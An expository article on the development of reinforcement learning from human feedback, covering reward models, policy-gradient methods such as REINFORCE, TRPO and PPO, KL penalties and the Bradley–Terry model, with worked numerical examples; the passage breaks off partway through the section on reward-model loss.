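# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it developed and the techniques it combined

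## The method in outline and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model using people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written measure of success. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for them and changes to score higher. Researchers developed RLHF on video games and simulated robots, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022.

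The method is useful because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula for the score, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The formula would have to calculate the score from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists such failures, including programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

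A person could demonstrate the task instead and let the machine imitate, but some tasks are hard to demonstrate too. Few people can fly a helicopter, and nobody has practice in moving a body with a dozen non-human joints. Many people who can neither specify nor demonstrate such a task can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) offered the intuition that judging a performance takes less thought than giving one. The same holds for much writing, since a reader can prefer one summary to another without having a formula for good summaries. Judging can still be difficult, though. When OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare a language model's answers, any two of them agreed about 73% of the time.

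Those contractors worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in three stages. Training starts with a language model, a neural network (a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters) that has learned to continue text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), paid labellers write good answers to a set of requests, and the developers train the language model to reproduce them. In the second, labellers compare several machine-written answers to the same request, and the developers train another network, the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving each answer a single score. In the third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy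 optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a term called the KL penalty keeps the language model close to its state after the first stage. The reward model replaces the labellers in this last stage because reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could practically judge.

Kaufmann and colleagues use the name RLHF for any reinforcement learning system whose objective is defined by human feedback, which for them includes corrections, advice and remarks in ordinary language as well as comparisons. Others use it for the whole three-stage pipeline, which has contributed to disputes over which stage deserves the credit. Here RLHF means only fitting a reward model to human judgements and then optimising a policy (the model in training) against that reward model by reinforcement learning. By this definition, SFT is a step before RLHF, not part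 of it. TAMER also falls just outside the definition, because its program chose whichever action it predicted the trainer would reward most, and Knox and Stone did not regard it as a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### The main dates

- 1952: Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry publish a statistical model that turns pairwise comparisons into scores.
- 1992: Williams, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presents REINFORCE, a family of rules for adjusting a network so that its expected reward rises.
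- 2008: Knox and Stone train a program to play Tetris from a learned model of a human trainer's approval.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, join a reward model learned from human comparisons to reinforcement learning with large neural networks.
- 2019: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carry that combination over to a language model, with a KL penalty.
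- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues train InstructGPT with all three stages.
- 2026: RLHF is one component among several in the later training of language models, as the researcher Nathan Lambert describes it in the RLHF Book, which reached print in July.

Several of these entries have forerunners. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace the 1952 model to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo, whose model Bradley and Terry rediscovered independently. A small field called preference-based reinforcement learning also emerged between 2008 and 2017, and Kaufmann and colleagues date it to two separate papers from 2011. The term RLHF came into use later as another name for much the same idea.

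### Tokens, responses and policies

A language model works on tokens, the pieces that software cuts text into before the model processes it. A common word is often a single token, and a rare word is often split into several. The version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given any text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

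The text that a user or developer supplies is the prompt, written $x$, and the whole text that the model produces for it is the response, written $y$. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

If a two-token response has a first token with probability 0.5 and a second with probability 0.2, the response has probability 0.1.

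A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token of existing text, most of it from the web. It continues a prompt and has no particular tendency to answer it. The RLHF Book compares two models' outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and John McCain, followed by dated news items and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size that had undergone SFT and further training on preferences, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. The base model had evidently learned the fact, but it produced a plausible piece of web text because its training had rewarded that. Ouyang and colleagues called this training objective "misaligned" with the aim of following a user's instructions.

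The letter $\pi$ stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model already fits this description, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Each token could also be treated as an action, and the algorithms do work at that level, but the score usually arrives only once, for the complete response. This makes the setting simpler than most of reinforcement learning. A program that balances a pole on a moving cart, by contrast, changes its next situation with every push. In the set-up of Ouyang and colleagues, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets one reward, and then the episode ends. This is called a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine that gives one payout per pull.

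The reward, $r(x,y)$, is the number attached to a response. Because the policy draws its responses at random, the quantity to raise is the expected reward, the average over all responses with each weighted by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,]=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

Training over many prompts averages this again over the prompts.

### Gradient steps, cross-entropy and on-policy data

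All three stages change a network's parameters by the same basic operation. The developers choose a quantity that measures how badly the network is doing, the loss $L$, and compute its gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters $\theta$ a short distance the other way:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

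where the small number $\eta$ is the learning rate. To raise a reward one steps uphill, with a plus sign. Training consists of many thousands of such steps, each based on a small batch of examples.

The loss in the first two stages is the cross-entropy. Suppose the network gives probabilities $p$ to a set of outcomes, and the training example gives the target probabilities $q$. The loss is

$$H(q,p)=-\sum_i q_i\log p_i.$$

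Usually the example contains one definite outcome, so $q$ assigns it a probability of 1 and the loss reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that outcome. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the network gave the outcome a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The loss is therefore largest for confident mistakes. In SFT the outcome is the next token of a human-written answer. For a reward model it is the labeller's choice between two outputs. Christiano and colleagues also let their labellers call two video clips equally good, in which case $q$ assigns a probability of 0.5 to each.

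The source of the training examples matters as much as the loss. Data are on-policy when the model being trained produced them. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes responses, receives scores, takes some gradient steps and then writes new responses from its updated probabilities. Human demonstrations are not on-policy, since people wrote them and the model might never have produced anything similar. The comparisons used to train a reward model fall in between. For InstructGPT, most of them concerned responses from models that had been through SFT only, and a smaller share came from models already trained with PPO. The further the policy moves during reinforcement learning, the less its responses resemble those the reward model was trained on.

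### KL divergence

Some measure of how far the policy has moved is therefore useful, and RLHF takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from information theory. It compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of an earlier stage, the divergence on a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

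The fraction is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over responses sampled from the policy. The average is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. If the policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. With the two models swapped, it is 0.51. RLHF puts the policy first, so the divergence increases little when the policy abandons some of the reference model's responses, but a lot when it takes up responses the reference model hardly ever gave. If the policy always returns a response to which the reference model gave probability 0.5, the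 divergence is 0.69. If the reference probability was 0.01, the divergence is 4.61, and if it was zero, the divergence is infinite.

Nobody can compute the sum over all responses for a real language model, so Ziegler and colleagues used samples. They drew a response from the policy and computed the logarithm of the ratio for that response alone. A single value can be negative, but the average over many samples approaches the true divergence. Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, so a program can compute the log ratio token by token.

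Cross-entropy equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ plus a term that depends only on the target $q$, so a gradient step that lowers one lowers the other. Supervised training reverses the order of the arguments, with the data first and the model second, so the loss is large when the model gives low probability to something people wrote.

### Three possible responses

The separate techniques are easier to follow with an example small enough to work by hand. It has one prompt and only three possible responses, A, B and C.

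| Response | Probability under the base model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

The base model's most likely response has a reward of 0, and C, which has the highest reward, is its least likely. The base model's expected reward is $0.6\times0+0.3\times1+0.1\times2=0.5$. A policy that always gives C would get the maximum possible expected reward, which is 2.

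The example has the form of a bandit problem, with one prompt, one response and one reward, but it is simpler than the real situation in two ways. Its rewards are fixed and known, whereas a reward model has to estimate them from people's choices. It also has very few possible responses. In one of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a passage by just 24 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,257 that allows more than $10^{112}$ different responses. No program can list them all and pick the best, so training has to use the few that the policy samples.

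## Policy gradients: learning from a score

Policy gradient methods train a policy using only sampled responses and their scores. They raise the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score, so better responses become more common over many samples. PPO, the version used to train InstructGPT, dates from 2017. It built on 25 years of improvements to a simple rule from 1992. That rule gave noisy estimates, did not identify which of many actions had led to a reward, and did not specify how large a step to take.

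### The score-function identity

Training needs the gradient of the expected reward $J(\theta)$ with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities of responses but not the reward that any given response earns, so

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

No program can compute this sum in full, and sampling does not help yet, because the terms lack the probability weights that would make the sum an average over the policy's own responses. A rule from calculus supplies them. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, and therefore $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Substituting this gives

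$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

A program can estimate the gradient of the expected reward by sampling responses from the model, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but any single estimate may be far off.

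Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ the score function, which is unrelated to the score a reward model gives. The technique of estimating gradients with this function is older than its use in machine learning. Baxter and Bartlett, in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), trace it to work from the late 1960s. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), list three names for it: the score function estimator, the likelihood ratio method and the REINFORCE estimator.

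The gradient in the final expression applies only to the policy's log-probability. The reward is treated as a plain number, so it can come from a source that can't be differentiated, such as a person's rating, a game's points or a program that checks an answer.

RLHF needs this property even though a reward model is itself a neural network, and so differentiable. The policy produces the reward model's input by randomly drawing discrete tokens, and a token cannot change by a small amount, so derivatives cannot pass back through the draw to the policy. Williams examined this obstacle in 1992. If a network's random output varies smoothly with its parameters, as a draw from a bell curve does, derivatives can pass back through the draw. If the output is either 0 or 1, the derivatives on the two sides of the draw need not be related.

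For a language model, the gradient of a response's log-probability is the same one SFT uses to lower the cross-entropy. A policy gradient step is thus a supervised step on the model's own responses, each weighted by its reward. A negative weight makes the response less likely.

In the three-response example, the network computes its probabilities from logits, one unrestricted number $z$ per response, using the formula $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the three logits are the parameters, the derivative of $\log p_i$ is $1-p_i$ with respect to the response's own logit $z_i$ and $-p_j$ with respect to each other logit $z_j$.

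| Response drawn | Probability | Reward | Reward times gradient, for logits A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | −0.6, +0.7, −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −1.2, −0.6, +1.8 |
| Weighted average | | 0.5 | −0.30, +0.15, +0.15 |

Each entry in the bottom row equals $p_i(r_i-0.5)$, so a logit rises when its response has a reward above the current average of 0.5. The logits for B and C rise by the same amount because C's reward is three times as far above the average as B's, but C is a third as likely. A step with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.49, 0.38 and 0.13 and raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.64.

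### REINFORCE and the baseline

No single sample produces that bottom row. In six draws out of ten the program gets A and changes nothing, and in one draw out of ten it gets C and makes a large change. This noise, or variance, was the first defect that researchers tackled. Williams built the remedy into the definition of REINFORCE, whose rule for changing a parameter $w$ is

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\frac{\partial \log\pi(y\mid x)}{\partial w}.$$

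Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the baseline, a number subtracted from the reward. The name is an acronym for the formula "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", where the offset reinforcement is $r-b$ and the characteristic eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability.

Williams proved that the average update points along the gradient of expected reward for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response. The reason is that the score function averages to zero:

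$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so multiplying the score function by a constant adds nothing on average.

However, the baseline can change the variance a great deal. In the example, the variances of the three components sum to 0.63 without a baseline and to 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5. If the rewards were 10, 11 and 12 instead, the true gradient would be the same, since only differences between rewards affect it, but the total variance without a baseline would be about 65. A baseline of 10.5 would bring it back to 0.25.

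If rewards are always positive and there is no baseline, every sampled response becomes more probable, including the worst one. Williams described this as a kind of biased random walk, which can end with the policy fixed on the inferior output. A common remedy was to use a running average of recent rewards as the baseline, so that only better-than-usual outputs gained probability. His theorem gave no grounds for choosing one baseline over another, and the mean reward does not minimise variance. In the example, a baseline of 0.94 gives the lowest variance, 0.15. Williams noted that the variance-minimising baseline is harder to estimate, and that Peter Dayan had found in simulations that using it gave only a slight gain in speed.

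Williams also had no general proof that REINFORCE converges, and he found it slow even when it succeeded. It was slowest in tasks where a network took many actions before receiving one reward, because it spread credit or blame evenly over all the actions.

### Critics, advantages and credit assignment

The credit assignment problem is working out which actions produced a delayed reward. It exists for language models too if each token counts as an action. The state $s$ is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a$ is the next token.

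Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, supplied the theory for a finer division of credit. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on, and let $d(s)$ be the weight of state $s$, according to how often the policy reaches it. Their policy gradient theorem is

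$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a).$$

The formula in the theorem does not include the gradient of $d(s)$, which would be very hard to estimate, even though changing the policy also changes which states it reaches. Running the current policy therefore provides all the samples needed, and a learned estimate can replace $Q$. Sutton and colleagues observed that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with a learned estimate of future reward, and had received relatively little attention. They also proved that a version of their approach converges to a local optimum if the learned estimate has a form matched to the policy.

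Actor-critic methods train such an estimate alongside the policy. The policy is the actor, and the critic is a second model that predicts future reward. The design is older than REINFORCE, and Williams cites work from 1983 by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed a class of these algorithms in which the critic learns by temporal differences. After each action, the program moves the critic's prediction for the old state towards the reward just received plus the prediction for the new state.

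The critic usually estimates the value $V(s)$, the expected future reward from state $s$ before the policy has chosen an action. Subtracting this from $Q$ gives the advantage,

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

which is positive if the action is better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Here $V(s)$ serves as a baseline that varies with the situation. In the three-response example there is only one state, its value is 0.5, and the advantages of A, B and C are −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5.

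A program has to estimate the advantage, and there are two obvious ways to do it. It can wait for the total reward that actually follows and subtract $V(s)$, which is unbiased but noisy, since later actions also affect the total. Or it can look one step ahead and ask how much the critic's prediction changed, which is less noisy but wrong whenever the critic is wrong. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, considered bias the more harmful of the two, because unlimited data will not remove it. Their estimator blends the two approaches:

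$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The term $\delta_t$ is the one-step change in prediction. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of distant rewards, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the blend. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate is just $\delta_t$. At $\lambda=1$ the predictions for later states cancel, leaving the actual discounted reward minus $V(s_t)$.

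Suppose a three-token response gets a final reward of 1, with $\gamma=1$. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.8 after it and 0.2 after the second.

| Token | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.30 | +0.45 | +0.50 |
| Second | −0.60 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| Third | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

With $\lambda=0$ the second token becomes less likely, because the critic's prediction fell after it, whereas with $\lambda=1$ it becomes more likely, because the response ended well. If that prediction was accurate, the second token was a mistake that the third corrected; otherwise, $\lambda=0$ penalises a good token.

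Schulman, Moritz and colleagues tested the estimator on a pole-balancing task and on simulated robots, and intermediate settings usually did best. For a two-legged robot with ten actuated joints, $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99 gave the best results, averaged over nine runs. The robot learned a stable running gait after the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience. When the robot had to stand up from lying on its back, $\lambda=0.96$ and $\lambda=1$ gave about the same results. The estimator became a standard part of PPO, although some later methods for language models, including GRPO, drop the critic.

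### Limiting the step: TRPO

A better gradient estimate does not determine how large a step to take. Too large a step does limited harm in supervised learning, where the data stay the same, but in reinforcement learning a bad step produces a bad policy, which then generates the next batch of data.

Suppose the program in the three-response example draws four samples, A, A, B and B, and uses them to predict how any new policy would perform. It weights each sample's advantage by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. B has a positive advantage and A a negative one, so the prediction is highest for a policy that always gives B. But the best response is C, which the program never drew. If the program adopts that policy, the probability of C falls to zero, and later batches will contain no samples of C to correct the error.

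Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, looked for a principled limit. The weighted prediction, which they called a surrogate objective, has the right slope at the current policy, but it ignores how a new policy changes the states that come up. They proved that true performance $J$ cannot fall below the surrogate $L$ by more than a charge for the distance moved:

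$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. At the old policy the two sides are equal. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side must therefore improve true performance, so a sequence of such updates never makes the policy worse. The bound is still in use: *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) gives it as the standard reason for keeping a policy update small.

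With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, $C$ is 39,600, so following the guarantee literally would allow only tiny steps. The guarantee also assumes exact advantages, so it doesn't protect against the sampling error in the four-sample case. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the sampled states, below a small number (0.01 in the robot experiments).

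Schulman, Levine and colleagues tested whether the fixed limit mattered by comparing TRPO with the natural policy gradient, an earlier method that moves in the same direction but uses a fixed penalty coefficient. They ran each algorithm five times on pole balancing and on simulated robots that swam, hopped and walked. Both methods did well at pole balancing and swimming, but only TRPO learned to hop and walk forward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. TRPO scored about 21 at Pong, level with the best earlier method, but at Breakout its better variant scored 34 against 168 for deep Q-learning, an established method that learns action values. Each game score came from a single run.

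### PPO and its clipped objective

TRPO was laborious to run because each update required approximately solving a constrained optimisation problem, using the curvature of the KL divergence. It also did not suit networks in which the policy and critic share parameters. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted similar stability from ordinary gradient steps, and they wanted to take many steps on each batch of data, where the basic policy gradient takes one. Repeated steps with the basic objective often led to "destructively large policy updates".

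Their method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the objective so that a sample stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the sampled action under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch. The clipped objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

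In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the clip range. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

Suppose a sample of response C has an old probability of 0.1 and an advantage of +1.5. At the start of the update, the ratio is 1 and the sample contributes 1.5 to the objective. Gradient steps raise the probability, and at 0.12 the ratio is 1.2 and the contribution is 1.8. Beyond that point the contribution stays at 1.8, so its gradient is zero and this sample no longer pushes the probability up. If other samples had instead driven the ratio down to 0.7, the unclipped term would be 1.05 and the clipped term 1.2. The objective uses the smaller, unclipped term, and its gradient pushes the probability back up.

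For a sample of response A, with an old probability of 0.6 and an advantage of −0.5, the contribution improves as the probability falls. It starts at −0.5 and rises to −0.4 when the probability reaches 0.48, a ratio of 0.8. It stays at −0.4 if the probability falls further. If the ratio had instead risen to 1.3, the unclipped term would be −0.65 and the clipped term −0.6. The minimum would again be the unclipped term, so the gradient would still push the probability down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move the probability too far in the direction the advantage favours, but keeps the gradient that corrects a move in the wrong direction.

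Each round of PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch, estimates the advantages, and takes many gradient steps on the clipped objective while also training the critic. The updated policy then becomes the "old" policy for the next round. In the robot experiments, each batch held 2,048 time steps and was processed ten times in groups of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps per batch.

The paper's main test of clipping used seven simulated robot tasks with three runs on each. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. They also tried penalties on the KL divergence from the previous policy, with a coefficient that was either fixed or adjusted automatically after each update.

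| Objective | Best setting tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | $\epsilon=0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Adjusted KL penalty | target divergence 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | coefficient 3 | 0.72 |
| Neither | | −0.39 |

The negative score comes from one task, a running robot, on which training without a limit ended with a score far below a random policy's. Some limit clearly mattered under these conditions. The case for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker because the gap is only 0.08, the table includes no measure of spread between runs, and clipping with $\epsilon=0.3$ scored only 0.70.

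PPO also beat tuned versions of several other methods, including TRPO, on almost all of the robot tasks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues then compared it with two other actor-critic methods, A2C and ACER, on 49 Atari games, with three runs per game. By average reward over all of training, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C 1. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C 1, with one tie. PPO therefore learned faster on most games, but ACER more often finished ahead. They stressed that PPO was much simpler than ACER and could be implemented by changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy gradient program.

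### How much of PPO's success is due to clipping

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine details in OpenAI's standard PPO code, besides the clipped objective, that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescaled rewards, normalised sensor readings, gradually lowered the learning rate and initialised the networks in a particular way. To separate the effects of these details from the effect of the algorithm, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without them on three simulated robots. They also trained a version of PPO without clipping. They averaged each result over at least 80 trained policies.

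| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with extra details but no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

Adding the implementation details changed the reward more than switching algorithms did. With them, TRPO came close to PPO on the hopper task and beat it on the humanoid. Comparing standard PPO with plain TRPO therefore overstates the benefit of the clipped objective, because the difference comes largely from these details. PPO without clipping roughly matched full PPO on the hopper and humanoid tasks but was clearly worse on the walker.

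Different learning rates probably explain why that last result seems to contradict the score of −0.39 in the original paper, since smaller steps can apparently have much of the same effect as clipping. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues kept the same learning rate when they removed the clipping. Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings and chose learning rates for the unclipped version that were five to seven and a half times lower than those for PPO.

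Engstrom and colleagues also showed that probability ratios can move outside the clipping range. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is identical to an unclipped one and can carry a ratio well past the limit. Clipping then sets the gradient for that ratio to zero, which does not bring it back. In their humanoid runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded 1.2, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. These results come from small networks that control simulated robots, and they do not settle how much clipping contributes when the policy is a large language model.

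### A limit on each step is not a limit on total distance

PPO's clipping and the KL penalty used in RLHF both keep a policy close to another one, but they use different policies for the comparison. Clipping compares the policy with the version that produced the current batch, which changes every round. If the probability of response C rose by the 20% limit every round, it would go from 0.1 to 0.89 in twelve rounds. The KL penalties that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested as an alternative to clipping also measured distance from the previous round's policy, so they put no limit on how far the policy could drift over many rounds.

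In RLHF, the KL penalty measures the policy's distance from the frozen reference model. In *Lecture 8* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Brunskill (2026) shows it as part of the reward, from which the program subtracts a multiple of the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The penalty changes the goal of training. With clipping alone, the best policy in the three-response example still always gives C, and PPO approaches it in small steps. With the penalty, that policy's reward is reduced by $\log(1/0.1)=2.30$ times the penalty's coefficient, and a policy that sometimes gives A or B can score higher.

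## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A policy gradient method needs a number for every sampled response, but a comparison only shows which of two responses someone preferred. To convert such choices into scores, reward models still use one of the formulas that psychologists and statisticians worked out between the 1920s and the 1950s while grading handwriting, ranking chess players and running taste tests.

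### From choices to a scale

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that the same person, comparing the same two specimens on different occasions, does not always choose the same one. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever impression is stronger at the time. The typical value is the specimen's position on the scale. If two specimens are far apart, one of them nearly always wins. If they are close, the choice is almost a coin toss. The proportion of wins therefore gives the distance:

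$$S_1-S_2=x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the two impressions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. $x_{12}$ is the proportion of wins converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, so it is 0 for 50%, 0.61 for 73% and 1 for 84%.

If every pair of specimens had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions, so Thurstone simplified the law in stages. The simplest version assumes no correlation and equal spreads, and he recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* he showed that when spreads are unequal, judges can distinguish two pairs equally often even though the gaps between them on the scale differ. For example, if the spread grows by half from the first specimen to the second, and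 by half again from the second to the third, judges may prefer the second to the first and the third to the second 71% of the time each, although the gap between the second and third is one and a half times the gap between the first and second.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo came to the problem through chess tournaments in which some players had met more often than others, so that counting wins was unfair. As Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo gave each player a positive strength $u$ and set the probability that player $i$ beats player $j$ at

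$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{u_i}{u_i+u_j}.$$

Zermelo then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable, a procedure now known as maximum likelihood, and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, use the same model, although Elo did not cite Zermelo and may not have known of the paper.

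Bradley and Terry's 1952 work grew out of food testing. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that no instrument measures flavour, and that tasters judge more easily and tire less when they consider only a few samples at once.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from his choice axiom, which assumes that the odds of people choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If someone picks tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and juice 10%, then without juice they should still pick tea twice as often as coffee. Hamilton and colleagues show that choices obey the axiom if and only if people choose each option in proportion to some positive strength. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Luce expected complex choices to fit the axiom less well, because people may first sort the options into categories and then choose within one.

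Luce's model is also a version of Thurstone's. According to *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), the two give the same probabilities if the impressions follow a double-exponential distribution instead of a bell curve. In practice the choice of distribution makes little difference to the fitted scores.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Reward models use the logarithm of the strength, $r=\log u$. Bradley and Terry had recommended this themselves, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces, because the logarithms lie on a linear scale. The probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

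$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss. If the labeller chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, it is

$$L=\log\!\big(1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}\big).$$

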